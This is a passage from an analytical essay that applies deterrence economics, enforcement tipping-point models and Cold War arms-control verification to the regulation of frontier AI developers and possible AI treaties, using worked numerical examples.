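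Becker explains the difference by saying that offenders like taking risks. Nagin puts more weight on the informal costs of arrest, such as family disapproval and lost social standing, which begin before any court passes sentence. Companies can suffer comparable losses, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) includes them in a version of Becker's rule for companies that handle personal data in India. In its illustrative case, compliance costs 100 million rupees a year. A violator has a 15% chance of a breach that leads to a sanction, which would bring a fine of 2.5 billion rupees and a reputational loss of 1 billion. The expected cost of violating is therefore 525 million rupees, and compliance would be cheaper at any chance above 2.9%. With fines already so high, the regulator's ability to detect breaches matters most.

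California's maximum penalty of $1 million would not deter a developer that saves $20 million by breaking a rule, even if detection were certain, unless the developer also expected to lose more than $19 million in business, staff or reputation.

Most of Nagin's evidence concerns individuals and street crime, so it may not apply to companies, where managers decide and shareholders pay the fine. *Profitable Misconduct* (Admati, Atkinson and Pfleiderer, 2025) argues that managers' pay contracts often undermine enforcement against both the company and the managers themselves. It also finds that penalty discounts for companies that report themselves or adopt compliance programmes can increase harm by making misconduct more profitable. If the developer in the example expected a 50% discount, its expected penalty at even odds would fall to $12.5 million, and it would skip the test. *Certainty of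 Punishment*, an article on environmental regulation, also cites studies in which explicit threats and coercive enforcement reduced compliance, possibly because they displaced managers' own wish to obey the law.

### The Harrington paradox

Firms sometimes comply far more than Becker's rule predicts. According to *Regulatory Dealing*, the US Environmental Protection Agency rarely pursues the violations it observes, and the expected penalty is small compared with the cost of compliance, yet firms comply a significant portion of the time. Economists call this the Harrington paradox, after Winston Harrington, who offered an explanation in 1988.

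In Harrington's model, the regulator sorts firms into a lenient group and a strict group, with different inspection rates and fines. It moves firms it catches violating into the strict group and lets firms it finds complying return to the lenient one. Suppose compliance costs $20 million a year. In the lenient group, inspectors catch 20% of violators each year and move them to the strict group without a fine. In the strict group, they inspect half the firms each year and fine violators $30 million. The expected fine there is $15 million, so a firm that looked only one year ahead would violate in both groups.

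A firm that looks further ahead does better to comply while in the strict group. Violating would save it $5 million that year, but it would lose a 50% chance of returning to the lenient group, which is worth about $12 million if the firm discounts next year's costs by 10%. The firm therefore violates in the lenient group and complies in the strict one. Over the long run it complies in about 29% of years, even though the expected fine is always lower than the cost of compliance.

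*An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement* (Cason and Gangadharan, 2006) tested the idea in a laboratory. Participants' behaviour changed less sharply between the groups than the model predicts, which the researchers attribute to limits on people's ability to work out the best strategy. *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted* (Raymond, 1999) showed that Harrington's result depends heavily on his assumption that all firms are identical and have known compliance costs. *Regulatory Dealing* proposes instead that an agency may trade leniency in one area for better compliance in another. Averaging could also explain part of the paradox. If inspectors ignore minor breaches and punish serious ones severely, the average penalty will look weak even though firms have good reason to avoid the serious breaches.

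Harrington's scheme could suit AI rules for companies that release several models a year and expect to continue. A regulator that caught a developer skipping a test could examine its next few models more closely. That threat would do little to deter a developer or state that needs to break the rules only once.

### Harm larger than the violator's assets

Lawyers call a party "judgment proof" when it can't pay what a court would order. Shavell (1986) observes in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that someone with $30,000 will treat an accident with a $100,000 liability exactly like one with a $30,000 liability. An electricity company with $100 million in assets might therefore build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses.

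The same could happen with an AI developer that has $1 billion in assets and a model with a 1% chance of causing $100 billion of harm. A $50 million safeguard that halves the chance would prevent $500 million of expected harm. But the developer can lose at most $1 billion, so the safeguard would reduce its own expected losses by only $5 million, and it declines. Insurance may not fix this, because most of the premium would cover losses that the developer would never have to pay if it were uninsured, and Shavell shows that such firms may rationally refuse to buy it.

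The number of AI companies in this position depends on the size of the harm. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, considered a liability of $20 billion, about the most he thought insurers could cover. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, judged that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could pay and that many start-ups could not. He put Anthropic's value at about $60 billion. The company was valued at roughly $1.75 trillion on its first day of public trading in November 2026, according to the Associated Press, so a $20 billion judgment would no longer bankrupt it.

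A large enough catastrophe would still bankrupt an AI company. In Noema, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil imagines an AI system that kills a million people. At an assumed $10 million a life, the damages would be $10 trillion, more than five times Anthropic's value on that day. Weil points out that once damages are enough to bankrupt a company, it has no financial reason to care how much larger the harm becomes. He suggests that courts award punitive damages after near misses, when a company can still pay. In a post for LawAI, he concedes that this may not work for dangers that aren't preceded by near misses.

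Regulators can avoid some of this difficulty by penalising the unsafe act instead of the disaster. If one skipped test in 100 leads to a disaster, a penalty imposed only after disasters must be 100 times as large to deter equally well. A developer with $1 billion can pay $50 million for skipping a test, but it can't pay $5 billion after a disaster. Garoupa and Obidzinski find in *The Scope of Punishment* that the two approaches deter equally in a simple model, though penalties for acts fall on more people.

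*Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) compares the two approaches on four considerations: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer can pay, whether the injurer might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run. For catastrophic AI risks, companies' inability to pay favours regulation, but their superior knowledge of their own models favours liability. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) generally supports using both.

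States seldom run out of assets, but others may be unable to collect penalties from them. No court can make a nuclear-armed state pay for a global catastrophe, so its penalty is limited to what other states are willing and able to impose.

### Gains that no penalty outweighs

Penalising the act works only if the penalty can exceed the violator's gain. Polinsky and Shavell (2005), in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, start from the constraint that a fine cannot exceed the violator's wealth. Fines can therefore deter a violation only if

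gain < chance of punishment × violator's wealth

If a company is worth $100 billion and has a 50% chance of being caught, no fine can deter a violation worth more than $50 billion to it. Skipping a report or a single test is worth far less than that, but a commanding lead in AI might be worth more. When Trout wrote, investors valued OpenAI at about 75 times its latest annual revenue, which suggests they expected a very large market. Trout considers the race for that lead a more serious distortion than inability to pay, partly because industry leaders believe that winning it could decide humanity's future. His intuition is that neither Sam Altman nor Elon Musk would behave much differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash against a major accident.

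The authorities may still be able to take away the gain. If they order a company to delete an illegally trained model before the company has used or copied it, the company has paid for the training and gained nothing. Deterrence again depends on the timing condition, because the authorities must reach the model in time.

A government might hope that a secret AI project would give it a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all its rivals. Suppose other states would respond to the project, if they detected it, with sanctions costing 5% of national income for ten years, or half a year's income. With a 50% chance of detection, the expected loss is a quarter of a year's income, so the project would be worthwhile if the government valued it at more than that. Some governments would surely value lasting military dominance, or preventing a rival from achieving it, that highly.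 But a government that thinks the technology is likely to escape its control has a reason to comply even without sanctions.

### Violators who do not expect to pay

A penalty also deters less if the violator thinks it might not have to pay. If the developer in the first example gives itself a 30% chance of going bankrupt before a court rules, its expected penalty with a 50% chance of detection falls from $25 million to $17.5 million, and skipping the test becomes profitable again. Delay alone can also weaken a penalty. A start-up that discounts future costs at 30% a year values a $50 million fine due in four years at about $17.5 million today, so it would skip the test even if detection were certain. A developer in a country that won't enforce foreign judgments may expect to pay nothing.

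The threat of prison doesn't deter someone who plans to die in an attack. Similarly, if an AI system killed everyone, including its developers, there would be nobody to punish and no court to do it. Developers who take that danger seriously already have a stronger reason for caution than any fine. Those who dismiss it aren't deterred either, because they don't expect the disaster that would lead to punishment.

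A state seeking dominance may become too powerful to punish if it succeeds. Suppose a secret project has a 40% chance of making the state dominant and a 50% chance of being detected. Other states can punish it only in the 60% of cases where it fails, so the overall chance of punishment is 30%. The more likely the project is to succeed, the less likely the state is to be punished. Penalties for early steps, such as buying chips in secret, avoid part of this problem because rivals can still punish the state at that stage.

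## When a few violations lead to many

In Becker's model, the authorities choose the chance of punishment. An agency with a fixed staff has less control over it, because each new violator makes punishment less likely for all the others. A level of violation that the agency has tolerated for years can then rise suddenly and sharply.

Mark Kleiman, an American scholar of crime policy, illustrated this with a classroom in *Positive feedback and strategic enforcement* (2009), a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy. If a child in a well-behaved class throws a spitball, the teacher can deal with him at once, and the others learn not to try it. In an unruly class, she is busy breaking up a fight, so the spitballs continue and the children learn that they can get away with almost anything. Kleiman points out that the same children and teacher could end up in either situation, depending on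 accidents at the start of the lesson. He and Beau Kilmer developed the idea with game theory and computer simulations in a paper for the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. The paper's abstract appears in Computational Legal Studies' *The Dynamics of Deterrence* (2009).

### The tipping point

Suppose 100 firms are subject to a rule. Breaking it gains a firm $2 million a year, and the penalty is $10 million. The regulator knows who the violators are but can punish only five of them a year, so if there are more it picks five at random. With v violators, where v is at least five, each faces a 5/v chance of punishment and an expected penalty of $50 million divided by v. Breaking the rule pays when

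2 > 50 ÷ v, that is, when v > 25

| Violators | Chance of punishment | Expected penalty | Does violating pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | $10 million | No |
| 10 | 50% | $5 million | No |
| 25 | 20% | $2 million | Breaks even |
| 50 | 10% | $1 million | Yes |
| 100 | 5% | $0.5 million | Yes |

With 24 violators, each expects to lose slightly more than it gains. Some go back to complying, which raises the chance of punishment for the rest, and the number of violators falls to zero. With 26, each expects a small profit. Other firms start breaking the rule, the chance of punishment drops further, and eventually all 100 do. Zero and 100 are both stable, and 25 is the tipping point between them. In general, the tipping point is the number of firms the regulator can punish, multiplied by the penalty and divided by the gain.

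Real firms differ, and some will break the rule whatever the regulator does. Suppose 20 of the 100 gain $12 million each from violating, more than the penalty. The regulator can tolerate these violations because the other 80 firms would still face a 25% chance of punishment if they violated, so they comply. But if six of those 80 break the rule in a bad year, the total reaches 26 and the rest have reason to violate too. If only three firms were beyond deterrence, 23 others would have to break the rule to tip the industry. A budget cut could also tip it. If the regulator could punish only four firms a year, the tipping point would fall to 20, the number of firms already violating.

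Tipping can also have causes other than limited capacity. *The propensity for disobedience* (Crokidakis, 2026) models a population in which each violator faces a fixed chance of punishment, along with social disapproval that fades as violation spreads. With the paper's illustrative numbers, everyone ends up violating if the chance of punishment is below 6%, and everyone complies if it is above 24%. Between those values, the outcome depends on how many people are violating at the start. At 15%, the population moves to full compliance if fewer than half are violating at the start, and to universal violation if more than half are. Two countries with identical laws and enforcement could therefore have very different noncompliance rates.

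### How to tip the system back

A regulator facing 100 violators could ask for more staff. If it could punish 21 firms a year, the expected penalty would rise to $2.1 million and firms would start to comply. Once fewer than 25 were still violating, it could go back to punishing five, so it would need the extra staff only temporarily. Kleiman and Kilmer also concluded that greater capacity can reduce the amount of punishment the authorities carry out. In the example, the regulator punishes five firms every year while all 100 are violating, and none once they all comply.

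Without more staff, the authorities can concentrate on named targets. Kleiman explains this with two people, Al and Bob, for whom compliance costs $10 and the penalty is $15. The authorities can punish only one of them. If both violate, each expects to pay $7.50, which is less than the cost of complying, so both violate. Now the authorities announce that if both violate, they will punish Al. Al complies, since violating would certainly cost him $15. Bob would then be the only violator and certain to be punished, so he complies too, and the authorities don't have to punish anyone.

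The regulator of 100 firms can do the same in batches. It names five firms and promises to punish any that breaks the rule. It can keep this promise even if all five break it, so each firm compares a gain of $2 million with a certain loss of $10 million and complies. The regulator has then used none of its capacity, so it names five more, keeping the earlier ones at the top of the list in case they relapse. After 16 rounds, 80 firms are complying. The remaining 20 face a 25% chance of punishment without being named, which is enough to deter them.

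A district of Lima tried this on people who owed property tax, in an experiment with 13,432 taxpayers described in *Using Divide and Conquer to Improve Tax Collection* (Kapon, Del Carpio and Chassang, 2024). The district ranked them by how much it expected to collect for the effort involved, then sent threats in small batches, moving on as people paid. The researchers estimate that the method would raise revenue by roughly 10% for the same number of collection actions. That gain is useful but far smaller than a jump from general evasion to general compliance.

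Concentrating enforcement can also fail. Kleiman's earlier report *When Brute Force Fails* recommended concentrating it by time as well as by offender. In *The Efficiency of Crackdowns*, public transport passengers played a game in which they repeatedly decided whether to buy a ticket. Bursts of frequent inspections worked less well than random inspections. Passengers can wait out a crackdown, but a firm at the top of a regulator's list stays there until it complies.

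Reacting quickly may partly make up for a small budget. *On the Power of Reaction Time in Deterring Collective Actions* (Jehiel and Leduc, 2025) models several people who want to break a rule together, each of whom gets a chance to act at a random moment. They succeed if the enforcer reacts slowly, but under certain conditions an enforcer who is quick enough relative to them can deter them whatever her budget. This gives regulators a reason to act quickly beyond the timing condition.

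### Hawaii's probation experiment

Kleiman cited two American programmes as signs that the principle could work. One was Hawaii's Opportunity Probation with Enforcement, or HOPE. People on probation serve their sentence outside prison on conditions such as staying off drugs. According to the Association of Prosecuting Attorneys' *Hawaii HOPE Guide*, officials in routine probation test for drugs too seldom and rarely punish failures, but when they do, the punishment can be months or years in prison. HOPE officials instead gave probationers a clear warning and then responded quickly to every violation, for example with a short stay in jail. This was zero-tolerance enforcement in the strict sense, but with mild penalties.

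*Managing Drug Involved Probationers with Swift and Certain Sanctions* (Hawken and Kleiman, 2009) evaluated the programme, partly through a one-year randomised trial. HOPE cut rearrests and revocations of probation by more than half, according to Straight Talk on Evidence, a website that assesses policy trials. The National Institute of Justice reports that HOPE participants received 138 days of incarceration, compared with 267 in the control group. Making punishment more certain had reduced the total amount of punishment, as Kleiman and Kilmer's model predicted it could. By January 2015, 28 states were using HOPE or a similar programme.

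The federal government then paid for a larger test. Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Outcome Findings From the HOPE Demonstration Field Experiment*, studied just over 1,500 probationers at four sites, which CrimeSolutions, a Justice Department database, lists as counties in Arkansas, Massachusetts, Oregon and Texas. The researchers randomly assigned them to HOPE or usual probation. The final report, *Evaluation of the Honest Opportunity Probation With Enforcement Demonstration Field Experiment* (2018), rates the programme's delivery as good to excellent. But HOPE did not reduce arrests, revocations or new convictions, and its median six-month cost was significantly higher.

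It is still unclear why the trials' results differ. Poor delivery is an unlikely explanation, given the high ratings. Usual probation in the four counties may have been better than Hawaii's, leaving HOPE less to improve, but usual probation also varied among those counties, and the results were much the same in each. Some of Hawaii's success may have been due to Steven Alm, the judge who started the programme, and other courts could copy his procedures more easily than his authority. Chance may also have inflated the first estimate. Programmes spread because of impressive early results, and such results are more likely than ordinary ones to be overestimates.

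Neither trial tested tipping directly. The researchers assigned individuals rather than whole court systems, so if HOPE had freed officials to supervise everyone better, the control group would have benefited too. The replication does cast doubt on whether offenders meet a condition that Kleiman and Kilmer set for their result, that potential offenders be "sufficiently deterrable". Someone addicted to methamphetamine may not meet it, though a company with lawyers and a budget is more likely to.

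### Focused deterrence and zero-tolerance policing

Kleiman's other example was a crackdown on drug dealing in High Point, North Carolina, that involved few arrests. It was a form of focused deterrence, in which the authorities warn a small number of selected offenders in person what will happen if they continue. *Focused deterrence strategies effects on crime*, a systematic review from 2019, stresses telling offenders about the threat directly, since a penalty can't deter people who don't know about it. The review covered 24 evaluations and found a moderate overall reduction in crime. None of the 24 was a randomised trial, so the true effect may be smaller. Further trials could also change the findings considerably, as the second trial of HOPE did.

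Zero-tolerance policing grew out of a different account of how violations spread. In 1982 James Q. Wilson and George Kelling argued that visible disorder, such as graffiti and public drinking, frightens residents off the streets. Strangers then see that nobody is in charge, and serious crime follows. Their argument became known as the broken windows theory, and New York's police took it as grounds for arresting more people for minor offences. The city's rate of misdemeanour arrests rose by 55% between 1993 and 2013, while violent crime fell by about 72%. Researchers disagree about whether the arrests caused the fall. *Disorder policing to reduce crime* (Braga, Schnell and Welsh, 2024) cites studies that found a large effect, a small one or none. It also notes that Wilson and Kelling insisted they had never used the term "zero tolerance".

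Braga and colleagues reviewed 59 tests of policing aimed at disorder, nearly all of them American, and separated two approaches. In 35 of the 54 tests with usable data, police worked with residents and other agencies to change the places where crime was concentrated. In San Diego, for instance, the authorities made property managers deal with disorder at troubled apartment complexes. The other 19 tests involved aggressive enforcement, meaning more arrests, summonses and stops.

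Problem-solving reduced crime significantly. The researchers put the reduction at 33.1%, but their formula measures how much worse the control areas did than the treated ones, so crime in the treated areas was about 25% lower than it would have been otherwise. For aggressive enforcement, the same calculation gives a reduction of about 9%, with a margin of error from a 23% fall to an 8% rise. The evidence doesn't rule out a modest benefit, but it gives no good reason to expect one. *Can Policing Disorder Reduce Crime?*, a 2015 review by the same team, reached the same conclusion from 30 tests.

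In the tipping model, announcing "zero tolerance" changes nothing by itself. If 50 firms are violating when the regulator announces the policy, it can still punish only five, and everyone will see that the other 45 went unpunished. The announcement may even do harm if officials use their capacity on minor cases. HOPE's failure is harder for supporters of zero tolerance to explain, because officials in the four counties largely kept their promise to respond to every violation, and it made no difference to reoffending.

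The success of problem-solving suggests that it helps to reduce the reasons to offend. In the example, a shared testing laboratory that halved the cost of compliance would cut the gain from violating to $1 million and raise the tipping point from 25 to 50. Doubling the penalty or the number of cases the regulator could handle would also raise it to 50.

### A handful of developers

Regulators of frontier AI deal with far fewer actors than a police force does, but compliance could still collapse. If a binding rule covered only the six companies that signed the White House Accord, and the regulator could punish one company a year with a $10 million penalty, the tipping point would depend on what a company gained by breaking the rule. It would be five violators if the gain were $2 million, but only two if it were $5 million. In the second case, a third violator would make breaking the rule profitable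 for everyone, so starting from full compliance, three companies' decisions to break the rule could be enough for compliance to collapse.

A regulator may realistically be able to pursue only one case at a time, because large developers can afford long legal fights and the EU's evaluation unit is small. But it can warn six companies in person and rank them in public, and their executives are more likely than most offenders to work out what the ranking implies. It could also promise to pursue whichever company broke the rule first. As Kleiman puts it, if nobody wants to be the first violator, nobody will violate at all. The promise would have little force if breaking the rule first were worth more to a company than any penalty the regulator could impose, as it might be in a race for a decisive lead.

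Violations can also spread through competition. If a company skips a safety test and releases its model a month early, rivals that run the test may lose customers, which gives them more reason to skip it too. Suppose that in the 100-firm example each violator adds $0.1 million to every firm's gain from violating. With 15 violators, the gain is $3.5 million and the expected penalty is $3.3 million, so violating already pays. The tipping point has fallen from 25 violators to below 15, even though enforcement hasn't changed.

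Violations can also discourage further violations. If skipping the test is valuable only as an advantage over companies that still run it, the advantage shrinks as more of them skip it. In a second version of his model, Crokidakis makes violation less attractive as it spreads, and the population settles at an intermediate noncompliance rate that rises or falls gradually with enforcement instead of jumping. Which version fits AI better probably depends on the rule. A company that ignores a reporting duty takes little from its rivals, while one that releases a much better model early could take a lot.

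### Loosening commitments because of rivals

In April 2025, OpenAI said in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that it may adjust its safety requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to first confirm that the risks had actually changed, to acknowledge the adjustment publicly, to check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and to keep its own safeguards more protective. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism. OpenAI's conditions would slow the spread of lower standards from one developer to another if it kept to them. But if every developer adopted a similar clause, each could lower its safeguards to just above those of the least careful developer, so a single lax release could weaken safeguards across the industry.

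In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a pledge from its original Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for limiting catastrophic risk. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company had promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The new policy, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, warns that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently suggested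 that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators.

Al and Bob reason the same way, since each prefers to comply if the other will. The case is weaker evidence that violations spread, because Anthropic changed its promise openly instead of breaking it, and rivals can move ahead quickly without violating anything. A company that wants to drop a costly promise also has an obvious motive to blame its competitors. The case does show that standards can fall across an industry while the noncompliance rate stays at zero, because companies rewrite their commitments before they would have to break them.

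Other developers have moved in the same direction. A third-party review found that leading AI companies had quietly backed away from some safety protocols, according to Iowa Public Radio's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026). The companies may have been copying one another, or responding separately to the same pressures, such as investors' demands for growth or the approach of capability levels at which keeping old promises would start to cost money. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers would need to know which company moved first and what the others knew at the time.

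Restraint can spread too, at least in public statements. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that on 12 September 2026 the four biggest AI companies endorsed slower development within nine hours of one another. Three days later, the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* warned that the companies' competing incentives could make an actual slowdown unlikely. Companies can endorse a slowdown easily and publicly, but actually slowing down is expensive, and they can't easily tell whether their rivals are doing it too.

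Secrecy can lead to more violations even without imitation. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2018) studies a country that suffers cyberattacks and can't be sure who is responsible. If one potential attacker becomes more aggressive, suspicion shifts towards it. The others then face less risk of retaliation, so they become more aggressive too. Something similar could happen if several states were capable of secretly sabotaging an AI treaty. A developer that wrongly believes its rivals are cheating also has as much reason to cheat as one that knows they are, so companies that comply benefit from being able to prove it.

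## How arms control decides which violations matter

During the Cold War, neither the United States nor the Soviet Union could get full proof that the other was keeping its promises on nuclear weapons. Verification, which means gathering and judging evidence on whether a party is keeping an agreement, always left some room to cheat. American officials therefore had to decide how much undetected cheating a treaty could survive.

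### "Adequate" verification

President Nixon told his delegation to the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) that an agreement should be "adequately verifiable". According to SIPRI's 1980s study *The politics of verification*, a treaty met that standard under Nixon, Ford and Carter if American intelligence would detect, in time for the United States to respond effectively, any cheating that posed a significant military risk or upset the strategic balance. Arms control specialists call a violation militarily significant if it is large enough to change the other parties' security, and the standard required timely detection only of such violations.

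Harold Brown, Carter's defence secretary, defended the second SALT treaty with an argument he called a "double bind". If the Soviets cheated on a scale small enough to hide, they would gain too little to justify the political risk. If they cheated enough to matter, the United States would find out in time to act.

Brown's argument works only if the largest violation that can stay hidden is smaller than the smallest one that matters. Suppose satellites would miss up to 100 extra missiles, and it would take 300 to change the balance. The Soviets could then hide 100 missiles but gain little. If better camouflage let them hide 400, or if a new treaty cut both sides' forces so far that 50 extra missiles would matter, they could hide enough to change the balance.

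One senator objected to the word "adequately" and suggested that Brown's wife would be suspicious if he told her he had been adequately faithful. Brown replied that it would depend on the alternative. The alternative to a treaty was usually no limit at all, and the Soviets could then have built the extra missiles openly.

### The case for strict compliance

The Reagan administration replaced the standard of "adequate" verification with "effective" verification. SIPRI quotes one formulation that called for "a positive assessment that the agreement is being carried out", not just a failure to detect important violations. Eugene Rostow, Reagan's first arms control director, took a more moderate position. He kept the old test, that the United States should detect real threats in time, and added that a treaty should leave as few ambiguous situations as possible.

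People who favoured strict compliance argued that small violations reveal intentions. A government that ignores a minor provision may also ignore major ones, and if nobody objects, it learns that it can go further. Smith (2020) gives a later example in *Verification After the New START Treaty*. Smith was on the staff of the Senate intelligence committee in 2010, when the Senate was considering New START, a treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. Official reports listed Russian violations of several agreements. The main exception was the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which Russia was already preparing to break. Smith is sure the Senate would have rejected New START had it known. In 2023 a bipartisan congressional commission concluded that over 20 years Russia had violated or failed to comply with nearly every major arms control treaty it shared with the United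 States (National Institute for Public Policy, 2026).

Small violations can also add up. Ten breaches that each enlarge a force by 1% together enlarge it by about 10%, though none would count as significant alone. Secretary of State James Baker dealt with this in 1992 by asking that verification also detect "patterns of marginal violations" that posed no immediate risk.

Another difficulty is that experts disagree about which violations are significant. In the early 1980s the United States discovered that the Soviets were building a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed such radars only along the edge of a country's territory, facing outward, so that neither side could use them to guide a nationwide missile defence. The Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue* lists the radar among the most serious Soviet violations and considers it militarily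 significant. *Monitoring, Verification, and Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control* (Podvig and Woolf, 2019) finds that the radar was part of an early-warning network and unsuitable for guiding a defence.

SIPRI preferred the significance standard, partly because monitoring sensitive enough to catch every small breach also raises more false alarms. It also distinguished people who wanted strict compliance from a more extreme group that demanded proof that there was no cheating. This group liked to say that "we have never found anything that the Soviets have successfully hidden". The statement is true by definition, so no inspection could refute it. Smith repeated it in 2020 as a reason for doubting that Russia was complying with New START.

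In practice, the United States combined the two approaches. It designed verification to catch significant violations, but it also objected to lesser ones when it found them. It pursued the Krasnoyarsk case for years, despite doubts about the radar's military value, until the Soviets admitted the violation and dismantled the radar. Its enforcement thus came close to zero tolerance, although its detection system could still miss small breaches. It is less clear whether such objections achieve anything. In *Verification Lessons Learnt from Strategic Arms Reductions*, Ifft considers the response to violations probably the weakest part of verification.

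### The INF Treaty and the return to significance

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned a class of American and Soviet ground-launched missiles. Reagan's officials had called for something stricter than "adequate" verification, but they defended this treaty with much the same test. Paul Nitze, Reagan's arms control adviser, told senators that verification was effective if the United States could detect any militarily significant breach early enough to respond and keep the Soviets from benefiting from it. Hafemeister (2005) quotes this definition in *Presidential Report to the Congress*, and the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* still used nearly the same one in 2011.

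At a hearing in January 1988, Nitze said that no inspection system could guarantee that the Soviets would hide nothing (Belcher 1988, *INF treaty safeguards unprecedented*). But he argued that a hidden force would lose its value because the Soviets could not flight-test the missiles without being noticed, and would trust them less each year. The CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence on INF Monitoring* adds that the Soviets could not train crews or maintain bases in secret either.

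Inspectors need to know how many weapons count as a "significant" force before they can plan a search for one. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Verification Technologies* (1991), a study for Congress, uses 50 illegal missiles as its example. Fifty SS-20s, with three warheads each, would have added 150 warheads to the roughly 10,000 the Soviets already had on long-range weapons. Senator Jesse Helms feared a much larger violation, saying that military intelligence data allowed for up to 300 medium-range missiles beyond the 650 the Soviets had declared. Nitze answered that the Soviet figures were broadly within the range of American estimates.

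By the end of May 1991 the Soviets had destroyed 1,846 missiles, including 654 SS-20s. The US government listed six violations, which Hafemeister attributes mostly to sloppiness and disagreements over procedure. In one, the Soviets briefly parked missiles just outside the boundaries of two elimination sites, and the two countries resolved this by redrawing the boundaries.

In a seventh, more troubling case, East Germany announced in early 1990 that it was destroying its SS-23s, a shorter-range missile that the treaty required the Soviets to eliminate. Until then, the United States had not known that any were in Eastern Europe. Three countries turned out to have 72 of them, compared with the 239 that the Soviets had declared and destroyed. Moscow said it had handed them over before the treaty took effect. Washington concluded that the Soviets had negotiated in bad faith and had probably violated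 the treaty. For those who wanted strict compliance, the problem was that a force of that size could go unnoticed for about two years, despite the most intrusive inspections yet agreed. Judged only by their significance, the missiles had made little difference, because the Soviets had by then lost control of the countries that held them.

### Why smaller arsenals leave less room for cheating

Podvig and Woolf point out that early arms treaties often set limits close to what both sides would have built anyway. A state that exceeded such a limit would have gained little, because the other side still had so many weapons.

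A side that secretly keeps 50 extra warheads has 0.5% more than its rival if the treaty allows each side 10,000, but 10% more if it allows 500. The military effect can be even larger. If the rival's warheads are all on missiles in fixed silos, and it takes two attacking warheads to destroy a silo, the 50 extra warheads could destroy 25 missiles.

| Warheads allowed | Violator's advantage | Rival's loss with 5 warheads per missile | Rival's loss with 1 warhead per missile |
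|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.5% | 125 warheads (1.25%) | 25 warheads (0.25%) |
| 500 | 10% | 125 warheads (25%) | 25 warheads (5%) |

At the lower limit, the rival could lose a quarter of its force to the same violation. Spreading the warheads over more missiles reduces that to 5%, so how each side arranges its weapons affects how much cheating it can tolerate from the other. *New START Verification* (Thielmann, 2010) quotes a 1976 article in which Nitze made a related point. He argued that cutting the number of launchers would not make the balance more stable unless the two sides also reduced and equalised throw-weight, the payload their missiles could lift.

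The extra warheads would be far less useful against submarines the violator could not find. A state sure it could retaliate after any attack can tolerate a fairly large imbalance. According to SIPRI, Americans who thought this way usually accepted the double bind, while those who believed that even a small nuclear advantage brought political leverage wanted stricter verification. The two groups could disagree about whether hidden Soviet missiles mattered even when they agreed on how many there might be.

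Around 1960, Jerome Wiesner, who became President Kennedy's science adviser, drew a curve showing that the fewer weapons a treaty permits, the more inspection it needs. If a treaty banned all nuclear weapons, a state with 50 hidden warheads would be the only nuclear power in the world. The United States had this danger in mind in 1946, when it offered to give up its nuclear weapons in stages, but only as an international authority took control of atomic energy. The Soviet Union wanted the ban to come before the controls.

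An AI treaty could face the most severe form of this problem. If one forbidden system could give its owner a decisive strategic advantage, even a single violation would be too many, however many ordinary systems the treaty allowed.

### Why a ban is easier to check than a cap

A ban may need more inspection than a numerical limit because smaller breaches matter, but it can also make violations easier to prove. Under the INF Treaty, an inspector who found one SS-20 in a forest after the elimination deadline would have proved a violation. If the treaty had allowed 650, the inspector would have had to find 651 and show that none had moved and been counted twice.

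New START capped deployed warheads at 1,550 and let each side decide how many to put on each missile. Smith explains that if inspectors found more warheads on a missile than Russia had declared, this would not prove that Russia had exceeded 1,550, since other missiles might carry fewer. The United States could make only ten warhead inspections a year, covering 2% to 3% of the force. Smith proposed telling Russia that any mismatch between a declaration and an inspection would count as a violation of the limit. That would turn a cap that was hard to check into a ban on false declarations, which a single inspection could expose.

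Tags work similarly. If every permitted missile carries an identifier that is hard to copy, a single missile without a valid one proves a breach. New START gave each missile and heavy bomber a unique identifier. A treaty could also confine permitted missiles to declared areas, so any missile elsewhere would be illegal. Governments could do the same with AI chips by registering each one and banning the rest.

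Bans also outlaw the activities that support a weapon. A country with 650 legal missiles can test them, train crews and run a factory, all of which would help hide a few illegal missiles. Under a total ban, any of these activities is suspicious.

The advantage shrinks if inspectors can't tell the banned item from a legal one. The Soviet factory at Votkinsk continued to make a permitted long-range missile whose first stage looked much like that of the banned SS-20, so American inspectors stayed at the gate and used X-ray equipment to check what came out. AI would present a similar problem if a forbidden training run used the same chips and buildings as a permitted one.

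### How many checks it takes

Let f be the chance that one random check finds a violation. If inspectors choose items at random from a large stock and 1% are illegal, f is 0.01. The chance that at least one of n independent checks succeeds has the same form as the chance of at least one catastrophe among n violators:

1 − (1 − f)^n

For a 95% chance of success, the chance that every check misses, (1 − f)^n, has to fall to 0.05. With f at 0.01, this gives

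n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.99 ≈ 298

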